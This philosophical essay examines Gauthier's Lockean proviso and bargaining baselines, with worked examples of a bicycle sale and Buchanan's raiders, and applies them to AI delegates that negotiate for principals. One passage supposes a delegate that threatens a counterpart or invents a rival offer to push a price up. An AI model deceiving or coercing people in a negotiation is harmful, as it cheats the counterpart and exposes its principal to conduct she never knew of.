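# Gauthier's Lockean proviso and the bargaining baselines of AI delegates

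## Gauthier's bargain, its starting point and the AI delegate

The Lockean proviso is a rule about what people may bring to a bargain. The version that the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier defended forbids anyone to better his own situation through interaction that worsens somebody else's. The parties to an agreement divide what they gain by agreeing, and the proviso determines what each counts as having beforehand. Gauthier (1986) gave it a chapter of *Morals by Agreement*, in which he tries to derive much of morality from the choices of rational, self-interested people.

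An AI delegate is an AI agent that negotiates and closes agreements for a person or firm, its principal. The counterpart may or may not have a delegate too. Gauthier did not write about such agents, so whatever the proviso implies for them is an inference from what he and his critics wrote about people.

### Why self-interested people would accept moral limits

Gauthier was a contractarian. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* traces that position to Thomas Hobbes. Contractarians hold that people are mainly self-interested, and that moral rules bind them because rational self-interest would lead them to agree to those rules. A rival social contract tradition, which began with Immanuel Kant and is best known today through John Rawls, starts from a commitment to justify moral rules to each person. Gauthier hoped to show, without that commitment, that even someone with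 no concern for others has reason to accept moral limits.

This looks unpromising, since a self-interested person should, it seems, refuse any limit on the pursuit of their interest. Gauthier (1983), in *The Incompleat Egoist*, answered with an example he adapted from the political scientist Russell Hardin. Ten people can each pay $5 for one unit of a public good, and every unit gives each of the ten a $1 benefit. If all pay, each receives $10 in benefits for $5. If *n* of the others pay, a person who also pays ends up with *n* − 4 dollars, and a person who holds back ends up with *n*. Holding back is better whatever the others do, so if each person makes the best available choice, nobody pays and all ten end up with nothing.

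Gauthier's solution was to look at dispositions rather than single choices. Someone who cooperates only with those she expects to cooperate will find partners for ventures that are closed to a known egoist. This works only if people can read each other's dispositions reasonably well, and Gauthier granted that whether they can is an empirical matter. An egoist might still think it cleverer to pretend to be cooperative. Gauthier replied that pretence may fail or be too much of a strain, and that nobody has shown it must always be the better policy. This modest reply makes real cooperation a rational option for many people, but it does not prove that every successful cheat is making a mistake.

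Most ventures can go ahead on many different terms, all of them better for everyone than no cooperation. People who are ready to cooperate therefore need a principle for choosing among the terms, and Gauthier thought they would settle on one by bargaining. His bargainers know who they are and what they can do, whereas Rawls places the choosers behind a "veil of ignorance" where they know neither their talents nor their place in society. Gauthier pointed out that people behind the veil are all alike and have nothing to bargain about, so one of them could choose for the rest.

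The bargain need not take place, because we can judge an arrangement by asking whether rational people would have agreed to it. Gauthier mostly used this test on the general principles of social life. The example below uses it on a single sale, which is a smaller and more literal application than the one he cared about.

### Relative concession and the price of a bicycle

Gauthier (1979), in *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality*, described the problem from the position of one bargainer. Her range runs from what she can expect without an agreement to the most she could get while everyone else still does minimally better than without one. Her concession in accepting a proposal between these points is the fraction of the range she gives up, measured from the top.

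The bottom of the range is the baseline, which Gauthier's book calls the "initial bargaining position". What the parties gain together by agreeing, over and above their baselines, is the cooperative surplus. With every gain measured from the baseline, the concession is:

*relative concession = (greatest possible gain − gain received) ÷ greatest possible gain*

A party's relative concession is 0 if it gets everything there is to get and 1 if it gains nothing. Gauthier's rule, minimax relative concession, selects the agreement in which the largest relative concession is as small as possible.

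In this example, which is not Gauthier's, a seller and a buyer bargain over a used bicycle. It is worth 30 to the seller and 70 to the buyer, so she won't accept less than 30 and he won't pay more than 70. These limits are their reservation prices. If they fail to agree, she keeps the bicycle, he keeps his money, and both gain zero. If they agree on a price *p*, the seller gains *p* − 30 and the buyer gains 70 − *p*. The two gains always add up to 40, which is the surplus and also the most that either could gain.

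So the seller's relative concession is (70 − *p*)/40 and the buyer's is (*p* − 30)/40. At a price of 60, the seller concedes a quarter and the buyer three quarters. At 50 each concedes half, and at any other price one of them concedes more, so the rule gives a price of 50.

Money stands in here for utility, the measure of how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another. Gauthier treated utility like temperature, as a scale with an arbitrary zero point and unit. He therefore measured concessions as fractions, which stay the same if the buyer's scale is stretched or shifted, so nobody has to decide whether a unit of satisfaction for the buyer equals a unit for the seller.

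Gauthier's 1979 argument implies that a rational seller would stop at 50 instead of holding out for 65. He argued that there will be no agreement unless somebody makes a concession at least as large as the minimax. If conceding that much were irrational for the seller, it would be irrational for the buyer too, because a policy that is rational for one person is rational for everyone, and they would lose a bargain that both of them want. Neither has any reason to concede more than agreement requires. The argument depends on the claim that both must follow the same policy, which an actual seller has an obvious reason to doubt if they can tell that the buyer is tired or inexperienced.

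In 2013, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gauthier stopped treating the matter as a bargain between maximisers and asked instead which outcome rational cooperators would choose if they were unwilling to leave any shared benefit unused. His new principle was to make the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible. The bicycle's price is still 50 under this principle because, as he had noted in 1979, the fraction a party gains and the fraction it concedes add up to one. Like the old rule, the new principle requires a baseline, because it measures gains from the point at which a party receives none of the benefits of cooperation.

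### When the baseline moves, the price moves

Suppose a second buyer has offered 50 for the bicycle. If the talks with the first buyer fail, the seller now gains 20 instead of zero. She will accept no less than 50 and he will still pay up to 70, so the rule sets the price at 60. Now suppose instead that there is no second buyer, but a shop down the road sells an equally good bicycle for 40. The buyer can gain 30 by buying there, so he will pay the seller at most 40, and the price falls to 35.

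The pattern is general. Write *s* for the seller's baseline and *b* for the buyer's, both counted from the original position of zero. The seller's lowest acceptable price is 30 + *s* and the buyer's highest is 70 − *b*. As long as these leave a gap, the rule picks the middle of it:

*price = 50 + (s − b)/2*

Each unit added to one side's baseline, or taken from the other's, moves the price by half a unit. A rival offer or a shop down the road can move the price harmlessly. But the formula contains only the sizes of *s* and *b*, so it gives the same 60 to a seller who got her 20 unfairly.

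Gauthier recognized the difficulty in his 1979 paper, which ends with an example set on an invented planet. The Purple People there have built an orderly and prosperous society, while the Green People, on a distant island, have squandered their resources and are close to collapse. The Purples could wipe out the Greens at no risk to themselves. One party of Purples, whom he calls Hobbists, reasons that without an agreement their best course is to do this and take the island. On this view there is nothing to bargain about, because the Purples' baseline already includes everything the Greens have.

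Gauthier thought this plainly wrong, but admitted that his theory could not yet explain why, because the concession rule applies from a baseline that is itself neither just nor unjust. He wrote that he needed something akin to the Lockean proviso to answer the Hobbists, but left its defence to what he called speculative enquiry. Seven years later the book supplied an argument. Its main idea, as Torek (1994) summarises it in *Liberties, Not Rights*, is that a rational person will keep a bargain only if its starting point was free of coercion. Gauthier therefore rejected both James Buchanan's baseline, what people hold after preying on one another, and John Nash's, the result of everyone's most effective threats. However, the argument gives people reason to accept the proviso only so far as they expect to gain from cooperating with those it protects.

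### The wording and parts of the proviso

The Lockean proviso is named after a condition in John Locke's account of property. Locke held that a person who mixes his labour with something unowned makes it his own, provided that he leaves "enough, and as good" for others. The American philosopher Robert Nozick thought this condition was meant to ensure that nobody's situation is worsened. Both applied it to the acquisition of things. Hubin and Lambeth (1988), in *Providing for Rights*, describe how Gauthier turned it into a limit on action in general and tried to derive from it every right that people hold before they have agreed on anything, including the right to their own bodies.

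Gauthier also loosened the proviso. On page 203 of *Morals by Agreement*, it forbids worsening the situation of others except when necessary to avoid worsening one's own. Two pages later, he states it more briefly as a prohibition on "bettering one's situation through interaction that worsens the situation of another". Lehning (1990), in *Right constraints*, calls this the central formulation, and Gauthier said it expressed the idea of not taking advantage.

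"Worsening" and "bettering" need something to compare with. Gauthier's comparison, on page 204, is with absence. Whether I have worsened your situation depends on "the outcome that you would expect in my absence". Whether I have bettered mine through dealing with you depends on how I would have fared in yours. How either of us stood yesterday does not enter into it. A breach of the proviso therefore has three parts:

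1. The other person is worse off than she would have been without me.
2. I am better off than I would have been without her.
3. My gain comes through her loss.

Gauthier illustrates the link between gain and loss with a farmer in a world without property. The farmer cultivates a plot that someone else would have used, leaving her with poorer land. This does not violate the proviso, because her loss is incidental to his harvest: he would have grown the same crop had she never lived. If she then seizes the crop, she violates the proviso because, in Gauthier's argument as quoted by Torek, she gains from the farmer's work and leaves him worse off than if she had not been there.

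In that case the farmer has gained nothing from the other person's existence, so there is no gain to link to her loss. The link matters as a separate condition when two people deal with each other in more than one way. If the farmer also sells milk to her, he is better off because she is there, and she may on balance be worse off because he is there, but his gain comes from selling the milk, not from her losing the better field.

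By the same comparison, ordinary competition does not violate the proviso. If two buyers bid for the bicycle and one wins at 60, the loser would have had it in the winner's absence. But the winner has not bettered himself through the rivalry, since he would have paid less without the other bidder.

Gauthier also distinguished worsening someone's situation from failing to better it, and the proviso forbids only the worsening. A seller who refuses to part with her bicycle leaves the buyer at zero, where he would be if she did not exist. More surprisingly, a seller who holds out for 69 also satisfies the proviso, because the buyer gains 1 and would have gained nothing without her. He concedes 39/40 of his possible gain while she concedes 1/40, and Gauthier would agree that no rational bargain looks like that. But the division of the surplus is governed by the concession rule, while the proviso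 sets the baseline from which gains are measured. Much of what people resent in hard bargaining therefore falls under the concession rule rather than the proviso.

### Difficulties with the absence test

Hubin and Lambeth show that the proviso gives bad results if we imagine either too much absence or too little. If we ask how someone would have fared had the other person never existed, a parent could mistreat a child terribly without worsening her situation, because without the parent there would have been no child. If we imagine the other person absent only for the moment, the proviso becomes too strict. The loser of a contest would have done better had the winner been away that day, and the winner may owe his reputation to beating someone, so an ordinary victory counts as taking advantage. Torek words the comparison as absence or "unavailability for interaction", which suits a sale best,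 since we then ask how the buyer would have done had this seller been unavailable.

Their other objection is harder to answer. It involves two cruel slave owners in one district, the second worse than the first. Without the first owner, his slaves would all have belonged to the second. By the absence test, the first owner has therefore not worsened their situation, although slavery is the clearest case of what the proviso should rule out. Under this definition, anyone can escape the proviso by showing that someone worse would have taken his place. Hubin and Lambeth observe that Nozick faces a similar problem, and they assume in their other criticisms that the definition can be repaired.

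There is also a dispute about how much the proviso entitles people to bring to the bargain. Gauthier argued that it secures to each person the use of her own body and powers, and then the effects of her labour. At that stage it protects her only against net loss. Somebody who takes her bicycle and leaves 30 on the doorstep has given what Gauthier calls full compensation, and she has no claim to the 50 she could have got by bargaining. She may refuse and name a price only once Gauthier adds exclusive rights of possession, on the ground that secure ownership benefits everyone. Torek argues that this last step fails, because taking something and compensating the owner in full leaves her no worse off than in the taker's absence, so the proviso cannot forbid it. If he is right, the sale of the bicycle presupposes a property right that must come from something other than the proviso.

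Lehning's broader doubt is that nobody agrees to the baseline in a theory called morals by agreement. The agreement starts from rights already in place, and Lehning thinks the theory would be stronger with two agreements, one on what people may bring to the bargain and another on how to divide the surplus. Gauthier answered that bargaining cannot begin until it is settled who the bargainers are and what they have. That is true of any bargain, but it does not show that he settles it the right way. His way relies on a moral idea, that people should not take advantage of others, which a pure egoist might not accept. The proviso can still be useful to someone who rejects the larger project, because it states a common complaint about unfair deals precisely enough to test the complaint on cases.

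### From the ideal bargainer to the AI delegate

In the 1983 lecture, Gauthier had an "ideally rational self" represent each person in the bargaining. These selves know everything about the abilities and interests of the people they represent, and since all of them are perfectly rational, none bargains better than another. Gauthier needed this assumption because he did not want morality to depend on who is good at haggling.

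Lehning found it odd that Gauthier treats everyone as equally skilled at bargaining but lets them bring unequal talents of every other kind to the bargain. Gauthier calls it a mistake to set those other talents aside. Lehning thought the assumption of equal skill was ad hoc, made to keep the procedure looking fair.

Like Gauthier's ideal self, an AI delegate is there to advance a principal's interests, but it lacks nearly everything else he stipulated. It may misjudge what its principal wants. It may also be a weaker or stronger model than the one it bargains with, as happened in Project Deal, a trial by the AI company Anthropic. Gauthier could set unequal skill aside because his bargain was imaginary. Nobody can set it aside when a delegate makes real sales, so his conclusions about ideal bargainers do not automatically apply to delegates. The proviso applies more readily because it concerns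 what people do to one another and does not assume that they are equally clever.

Applying the absence test to a delegate requires deciding whose absence to consider, which Gauthier never had to do. Suppose the seller would have got 50 for the bicycle by haggling for herself, and her delegate gets 60. The buyer is 10 worse off than if only the delegate were absent, but 10 better off than if the seller were absent too, because then there would be no bicycle to buy. Gauthier compares the interaction with the absence of the other party to it, and the party to a sale is the principal, who owns the bicycle and keeps the money. The more faithful reading therefore removes both the delegate and the seller. On that reading, a principal does not break the proviso merely by sending someone or something that bargains better than she does.

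An unfair baseline can enter a bargain between delegates in two ways. The first is through what the principal already holds. If a firm has gained an advantage worth 20 by making the counterpart worse off, the price moves by 10 even if the firm's delegate is perfectly courteous and honest, and the fault lies in the holdings. The second is through the delegate's own conduct. A delegate that threatens the counterpart, or invents a rival offer of 50 for the bicycle, can produce the same price of 60 for a principal who started with only a bicycle and doesn't know what her delegate did.

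## Gains taken by force before the bargain

Someone who has taken something by force can then offer peace on terms that may leave both sides better off. Gauthier designed the proviso mainly to deal with such offers. *Morals by Agreement* illustrates the problem with a society of masters and slaves. Slavery burdens both groups, because the masters have to enforce it and the slaves have to endure it. Both would gain if the masters gave up coercion and the slaves kept serving voluntarily. If each side's position under slavery is an acceptable baseline, this bargain looks reasonable and the freed slaves ought to keep serving. Gauthier thought they would have no reason to do so once the coercion had stopped.

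Gauthier's main target was Buchanan, an American economist who had started his own social contract from a position of this kind in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975). Gauthier complained that such a contract rewards people for taking advantage of others and that the losers won't keep to it. His argument has to rest mainly on the second complaint, because he wanted to persuade people who don't care about fairness.

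### Buchanan's two-person world

In Torek's description, Buchanan imagines two people and one scarce good, which falls from the sky on each of them in fixed amounts. Each can put effort into taking some of what fell on the other and defending what they have. Eventually their raids and defences settle into a stable pattern, and Buchanan calls the resulting holdings the natural distribution.

Suppose that A and B each receive 50 units every year. (The numbers are not Buchanan's.) A, the better fighter, takes 25 units from B, and each spends 10 on the struggle, so A ends the year with 65 and B with 15. By making peace, they could save the 20 units they spend fighting.

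If they bargain from the natural distribution, either could gain at most 20, and Gauthier's concession rule gives each of them 10. A then has 75 and B has 25. Under this agreement B hands over 25 units a year, the same amount A used to take, and A no longer has to fight for them. On the baseline Gauthier derives from the proviso, each starts with the 50 units that fell on them and keeps them. There is no surplus to divide, so they agree only to leave each other alone.

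The concession rule is the same in both bargains, so it can't be what makes one of them unfair. *An Analysis of Gauthier's Reasoning about Morals* quotes Gauthier's claim that "fair procedures yield an impartial outcome only from an impartial initial position". Buchanan could answer that this assumes what Gauthier needs to prove. In Buchanan's theory, rights come from the contract, so before it B has no right to her 50 units, and A does not steal from her when he takes half of them. Gauthier holds that rights come before the contract, so he needs a reason for A to respect rights that A never agreed to.

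### Threats that would hurt the person who makes them

In the natural distribution, people fight only to the extent that they gain from it. Nash's baseline, the threat point, is the outcome that would follow if each person carried out their most effective threat. It can include more fighting, because a threat can be effective even when carrying it out would be wasteful. Torek traces the idea to a 1953 paper by Nash, while Gauthier attributes this choice of baseline to another game theorist, John Harsanyi.

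Suppose A can spend 5 more units to destroy the 15 that B has left, and B has no comparable threat. If he did it, he would have 60 and she would have nothing. He would never do it for its own sake, since he would lose 5 units and get nothing for them. But if bargaining starts from that outcome, peace is now worth 40 units, the rule gives half to each, and they end with 80 and 20. The threat raises A's final share by 5 units.

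| Baseline | A and B before the bargain | A and B after it |
|---|---|---|
| Natural distribution (Buchanan) | 65 and 15 | 75 and 25 |
| Threat point (Nash) | 60 and 0 | 80 and 20 |
| Proviso, as Gauthier applies it | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |

Gauthier had doubts about threats of this sort before he wrote the book. In *The Maximum Claims of Gauthier's Bargainers* (1982), David Braybrooke notes that Gauthier would count a threat as spurious if carrying it out hurt the threatener "ever so little". By that standard, B can ignore the threat to destroy her last 15 units but can't so easily ignore the raids, because A profits from them.

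### Would the weaker party keep paying?

Gauthier's argument about compliance starts after the bargain, when A has stopped raiding and B is supposed to hand over 25 units a year. In Buchanan's theory, B should comply because both of them would otherwise return to the natural distribution. Gauthier replied that this threat is unreal, because going back would benefit no one. Torek reports that Gauthier also argued that handing over the units would let A profit from violence he no longer commits and would invite other people to use force before bargaining. The blog post *24. Morals by Agreement* quotes Gauthier's conclusion: if you seize the products of my labour and then propose a deal, "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply."

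The claim that nobody would benefit from going back to fighting is true if we compare fighting with the bargain, since A would fall from 75 to 65 and B from 25 to 15. But once B stops paying, A has only the 50 units that fall on him, and he can get 65 by fighting again. His threat to fight is therefore credible, and B can work out that she must keep paying him something. She can safely pay less than 25, because A does better at peace as long as he gets more than 15 from her. On these figures, self-interest moves the two of them from 75 and 25 to about 65 and 35, which is still a long way from 50 and 50.

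The argument works much better when the two are nearly equal in strength. Suppose A takes only 8 units, and each of them still spends 10. A then has 48 and B has 32. He would do better if both stopped fighting, but he can't stop alone, because B would start raiding him. A bargain from this baseline gives them 58 and 42, so B owes him 8 units a year. If she refuses to hand them over but leaves his share alone, A has 50. His threat to go back to war is then empty, because war would leave him with 48. He could gain from fighting only by getting a better bargain afterwards, and he can't hope for that if he knows B won't honour such bargains.

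So it matters whether the stronger party gains more by using force than he loses. Gauthier seems to have recognised this limit. According to *24. Morals by Agreement*, he conceded that people with a large technological advantage may find it rational to coerce others instead of cooperating with them, and he ended the chapter by confining the proviso to relations between equals. The blogger supposes that this is because the winner of a one-sided fight gains more than he loses in fighting it. Slavery is an awkward example for an argument that works best between equals, since masters are usually far better armed than slaves.

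A defender of Gauthier could point out that A saves his 10 units only by disarming, and that he would have to pay to rearm. If rearming cost 20, he would end his first year of renewed fighting with 45, less than the 50 he gets by leaving B alone. Over two years, however, he would get 110 units instead of 100. The cost of rearming protects B if A is impatient or the cost is very large.

In a note, Torek raises another doubt about the unreal threat but doesn't press it. When Gauthier defends the concession rule, he says that a person's larger stake in an agreement "increases the pressure on her to reach agreement". This means people make concessions partly because they fear ending up without a deal. To Torek this looks like the same threat that Gauthier dismissed when Buchanan relied on it. One could reply that people who are still bargaining have no deal yet, whereas B has already signed one.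 The reply is weaker if the agreement runs from year to year, because B's refusal to pay then amounts to reopening the talks.

### Who has reason to accept the proviso?

Gauthier's case for the proviso depends on what people expect to gain from cooperation, and the example can show how large that gain must be. Suppose A and B could run a joint venture worth 60 units a year, and that B will join only if A leaves her share alone and they divide the proceeds equally. A would then have 80, compared with the 65 he gets by fighting. If the venture were worth 20, he would have only 60 and would go on fighting. He breaks even when it is worth 30, so B's refusal to work with people who rob her protects her only if the venture is worth more than that.

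Gauthier calls a disposition like hers narrow compliance. A narrowly compliant person keeps agreements that are fair or nearly fair, while a broadly compliant person keeps any agreement that is better than none. If B were broadly compliant, A could insist on 75 and 25 as the starting point and also take half the venture's proceeds, which would leave him with 105 and her with 55, rather than the 80 she gets with narrow compliance.

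But A could also refuse every venture that doesn't start from 75 and 25, and if neither gives way, they lose the 60 units. Why should A be the one to give in? Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, credits Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman with finding a problem in Gauthier's definition of narrow compliance, and proposes an amendment that he thinks solves it. A sound definition would settle which agreements a narrowly compliant person keeps, but A would still need a reason to deal with her on those terms.

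Gauthier answers by appealing to the equal rationality of the people involved. He argues that cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable and depends on ideologies, entrenched historical factors and differences in technology, all of which he thinks undermine equal rationality. This is plausible for ideology. Slaves who serve willingly because they believe they are natural inferiors have made a mistake, and may stop serving when they discover it. It is much less plausible for technology, since someone who gives in to a better-armed opponent need not have reasoned badly.

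Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, argues more generally that Gauthier assumes his moral standards at the start instead of deriving them. He assumes that the bargainers all want to leave the state of nature and pursue mutual advantage. In her view, this in effect gives them equal bargaining power and builds impartiality into his idea of a fully rational person. She thinks real people will follow their own interest when it conflicts with the mutual interest. Her objection fits the case where A nets 15 units a year by raiding and B has little to offer him. A's self-interest gives him no reason to settle for 50, and a premise that removes the advantage of his strength comes close to assuming that he should. The objection is weaker where B has a valuable venture to withhold, because A's own interest then gives him a reason to leave her alone.

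### Why should the first holder count?

Even someone who accepts the proviso might reject 50 and 50 as the baseline, because Torek argues that the proviso doesn't produce it. Certain units fall on B by pure chance. If she were not there, they would land on the ground, where A would eventually find and use them. Alone, A would have had all 100 units, and with B around he has 65. Under the absence test, then, he has not bettered his situation by taking some of the units that fell on her. He has made B worse off, but the proviso forbids that only when he betters himself through it. Torek concludes that where the good falls has no rational or moral significance for the agreement.

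The result changes if B produces her 50 units by working. Without her, those units would not exist and A would have only his own 50, so the 15 units he nets by raiding come from her loss. The same is true of the masters, who live off work that nobody would do if the slaves were absent. The proviso therefore gives much stronger grounds for condemning slavery and the robbery of producers than for condemning the seizure of land, minerals or anything else that was there before its holder.

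Most goods are a mixture of work and natural resources, which makes the line hard to draw. In one of Torek's examples, a farmer grows corn on a very fertile plot that a neighbour would otherwise have used. The neighbour, who is allergic to corn, seizes his crop, burns it on her own poorer field to enrich the soil, and grows wheat there. The farmer has lost his harvest, but she has only recovered what she would have had without him, and with more trouble. The proviso does not forbid what she did, and he gets no compensation, though he may resist her. Torek concludes more generally that the proviso leaves people free to compete for natural resources and gives them few rights against interference.

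By this reasoning, the proviso would not forbid the Purple People to take the Greens' island, even though Gauthier wanted it to restrain them. If the Greens did not exist, the island would be empty and the Purples could occupy it, so seizing it would leave them no better off than they would have been in the Greens' absence. The proviso would still forbid them to enslave the Greens or live off their work. To rule out taking the land, Gauthier would need a separate reason for respecting whoever was there first. Torek thinks that defenders of property need a richer moral foundation than the one Gauthier starts from, and this seems right.

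### Holdings that began in force

Few people bargain over things they seized themselves. Suppose A and B die after making the bargain that gave them 75 and 25, and their children take over the arrangement. A's son now collects 25 units a year from B's daughter, though he has never coerced anyone. Gauthier requires, in words that Torek quotes, that what a person brings to the bargain must "have been initially acquired by him without taking advantage of any other person". If "by him" refers only to the son, he received his claim as a gift and the baseline stays at 75 and 25. If the test applies to whoever first took the units, the baseline returns to 50 and 50. The stricter reading suits Gauthier's purpose better, since a predator could otherwise make his gains legitimate by giving them away.

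The stricter reading also puts nearly everything in doubt because, as *24. Morals by Agreement* observes, people have at some time taken almost every piece of land on earth by force. Gauthier also concedes that people will acquiesce in a deal that reflects past coercion if it is better for them than no deal. The post gives the example of South Africa, where ending apartheid did not require undoing every act of colonialism. The concession is a sensible description of how people behave, but it weakens the compliance argument. If B's daughter keeps paying because 25 units are better than 15, an unfair bargain can last for generations. Gauthier can still call the bargain unfair, but he can't cite its collapse as evidence.

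Force is also only one source of unequal starting points. In the subtitle of *The Maximum Claims of Gauthier's Bargainers*, Braybrooke asks whether "the fixed social inequalities" are acceptable. He measures what a person gains from society against the least that would give her an incentive to help establish and maintain it. Someone with more to fall back on has a higher minimum, and a rule that divides gains above the minimum preserves that lead. The proviso would remove the part of the lead that comes from taking advantage of others, but not the part that comes from talent, health or luck. Braybrooke quotes the seventeenth-century clergyman Jeremy Taylor, who thought a man's superior gifts "no more praise to him than it is that he was born in Italy". Gauthier never claimed that people deserve such gifts. He thought that nobody loses anything when someone else has them, which is true of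 most talents, though not of a talent for fighting.

### Gauthier's later theory

According to Uzan-Milofsky, Gauthier defended his 1986 theory against critics until 1993 and then changed his position. She reports that he came to think he had started from the wrong problem, the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, which has the same structure as the ten people and the public good, each person does better by holding back whatever the others do. He now thought a theory of cooperation should solve an assurance game, in which each person wants to cooperate as long as the others will too, and the difficulty is trust. He also moved away from utility maximisation and took a new interest in Hobbes's idea of public reason, and she thinks the three changes together forced him into a serious turn toward Rawls. Starting from an assurance game makes cooperation easier to defend, but trust would not solve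 A's problem with B, because he would rather rob her than leave her alone even if he trusted her completely.

Hurley's *Rational Deliberation*, a review of Gauthier's essay collection of the same title, describes the standard of rationality that replaces maximising one's own utility in Gauthier's 2013 theory. Under this standard, rational people coordinate on a Pareto-optimal outcome, meaning that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. The outcome should also be better for them than what they would get if each made the best reply to the other.

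In Buchanan's world, best replies lead to the natural distribution of 65 and 15, which Pareto-optimality rules out because fighting wastes 20 units. Divisions of 75 and 25 and of 50 and 50 are both Pareto-optimal. Both people do better under the first than by fighting, but A would do worse under the second. Taken alone, the new standard of rationality would therefore favour Buchanan's bargain over Gauthier's. Gauthier avoids this result by keeping the ban on bettering oneself by worsening another. Hurley presents this ban, together with the requirement that cooperation be fair, as part of what Gauthier means by mutual advantage.

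Gauthier's account of why people should respect such requirements also changed. His late essays compare morality with friendship. Someone who acts only for his own benefit is not a true friend and so misses the benefits of friendship. Likewise, someone who keeps promises only when it benefits him is not a true cooperator. Hurley reports that Gauthier no longer thinks the direct effect on a person's preferences or benefit determines the weight of a moral reason, although benefit can still count for or against a whole practice. This is a more believable picture of moral people than the one in the 1986 book, but it gives A a weaker argument in his own terms, since he can still ask whether joining the practice is worth 15 units a year to him.

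One objection applies to both the early and late theories. The bargain that starts from 50 and 50 never took place, so it is unclear why A should be bound by what he would have agreed to if he had never raided anyone. A man might have sold his winter coat for very little during a heatwave, but if nobody made him an offer, nobody has a claim to the coat in January. Gauthier replied in 2013 that since the ideal bargain can't take place, living by its terms brings a society as close as possible to a voluntary association. That is a good reason for somebody who already wants to live in such an association, but it is hard to see how it gives A a reason if he doesn't care whether B takes part willingly.

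### When a delegate bargains from what its principal holds

Delegates make actual agreements, so the objection to hypothetical bargains matters less for them. The baseline problem is more pressing, because a delegate that knows only its principal's present position will treat that position as the starting point. In the bicycle example, suppose the seller has a second buyer who would pay 50. With that offer in hand, she should get 60 from the first buyer. Before the talks, the first buyer frightens his rival away, then tells his delegate only that he wants the bicycle and will pay up to 70. The delegate finds a seller with no other offers, applies the concession rule without lying, and settles at 50. The intimidation has saved the first buyer 10, and his delegate doesn't know it took place.

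The seller ends with a gain of 20. She would have gained the same if the first buyer had never existed, because she would have sold to his rival for 50, so he has not worsened her situation overall. But Gauthier applies the proviso to the starting point. In the summary that *24. Morals by Agreement* quotes, he requires that nobody be worse off in the initial bargaining position than she would be with no interaction. Without the first buyer, the seller would have had a gain of 20 to fall back on, and his intimidation reduced that to zero. A delegate that followed the proviso would bargain as though the rival's offer still stood, and would pay 60.

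There is a respectable case for letting delegates take holdings as they find them. The philosopher Eric Mack, whose view Torek summarises, argues that many different systems of property can be justified, and that where a justifiable one is already established, only its rules bind people. A delegate could then rely on legal ownership without investigating every bicycle's past, which would be a large task for a single sale even if the facts were available. However, Mack's argument covers only justifiable systems, and it protects what people hold under the rules. The first buyer broke the rules when he threatened his rival, so the argument does not protect the advantage he gained.

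Delegates could also make credible the threats that Gauthier considered spurious. B can ignore A's threat to spend 5 units destroying her last 15, because A would change his mind when the time came. But if A gives a delegate the power to carry out the threat and an instruction he can't withdraw, changing his mind won't stop it. B then has to take the threat as seriously as she would a profitable raid. Gauthier's moral objection to the threat point remains, but B can no longer rely on a rational person's unwillingness to carry out the threat.

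Automatic enforcement similarly weakens the compliance argument. Uzan-Milofsky explains Gauthier's project through the Fool in Hobbes's *Leviathan*, who asks why he should keep an agreement when breaking it would benefit him. Hobbes's answer was a sovereign strong enough to enforce agreements. Gauthier hoped that people would keep them because they had come to accept the constraint, and he expected this willing compliance to fail when a bargain starts from force. Suppose B's delegate accepts 75 and 25 and authorises an automatic transfer of 25 units a year from her account. B never gets the chance to withhold a payment, and A doesn't need an army or threats, so the bargain that Gauthier expected to break down lasts as long as the transfers do.

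Enforcement of this kind can also make coercion worthwhile where it was not before. In the example of near equals, A gets 48 by fighting and would have 50 if both kept the peace, so he has no reason to fight if B will later refuse to give him anything for stopping. But if one year of fighting can get him an automatic transfer of 8 units a year, he loses 2 units once and has 58 every year afterwards. B could refuse to sign, but she has 32 while the fighting lasts and would have 42 under the agreement. Once the fighting has started, her delegate would serve her badly that year by refusing, though if A had known beforehand that it would refuse, he would have had no reason to start. Anyone who wants the proviso to protect her therefore has to build the refusal into the delegate, or into the system that makes the transfers, before A decides whether to fight.

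## The upstream polluter and other harms the proviso allows

Gauthier (1986) wanted to keep the gains of raiders and slave owners, who live off their victims, out of the starting point of a bargain. But the proviso does not forbid people from doing serious harm when they get nothing from those they harm.

In Gauthier's own example, two people live by fishing on a river, and the man upstream dumps waste in the water, killing many of the fish that the woman downstream would have caught. Hubin and Lambeth quote Gauthier's verdict that the polluter does "not violate the proviso".

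Some invented numbers show why. Suppose the man catches 100 fish a week whatever he does with his waste. Hauling it away would take effort worth 10 fish, and dumping it cuts the woman's catch from 60 to 30. If she did not live there, he would still dump the waste, save the same effort and catch 100 fish. He has made her much worse off, but he has gained nothing from her being there. If he had to haul the waste away for her sake, he would be left with the equivalent of 90 fish, fewer than if she had never lived there.

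Gauthier wanted to stop people from using one another, and the polluter is not using anyone. Hubin and Lambeth say many people would take the case to show that the proviso is too weak, though presumably it did not trouble Gauthier. Nozick would side with the woman because, as Torek explains, he requires polluters to compensate the people they hurt, whether or not the polluters benefit from having those people around. That is closer to what most people would think about a man who destroys half his neighbour's living to save himself a little trouble.

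### When the polluter starts to trade

Gauthier's verdict changes once the two trade. According to Torek, Gauthier holds that people who intend to trade with one another owe full compensation for all the costs their activities impose. The pollution reduces the woman's catch and so increases her demand for the man's fish. This gives him an advantage when they trade, so he now gains from her loss.

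Suppose she makes nets, and a net is worth 25 fish to him. With a full catch she would ask 20 fish for it, but now that she is short of food she accepts 10. He ends up with the equivalent of 115 fish, 15 more than if she did not exist. She has 40 fish and one net fewer, whereas without him she would have 60 fish and the net.

On Gauthier's short wording, the polluter breaks the proviso only as long as he is better off than he would be in her absence, so he could comply by giving back 15 fish. She would still be worse off than if he were absent. To compensate her fully, he would have to give back more than 15 fish to make up her whole loss, and he would rather haul the waste away for 10.

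Lehning quotes a passage from Gauthier that supports the heavier duty. Gauthier imagines someone choosing principles without knowing who in society she is, and concludes that mutually beneficial interaction "must preclude the unilateral imposition of costs by one person on another". He then derives the ordinary proviso from this, using the other person's absence as the baseline. His reason is broader than the proviso, since the polluter who never trades also imposes costs unilaterally.

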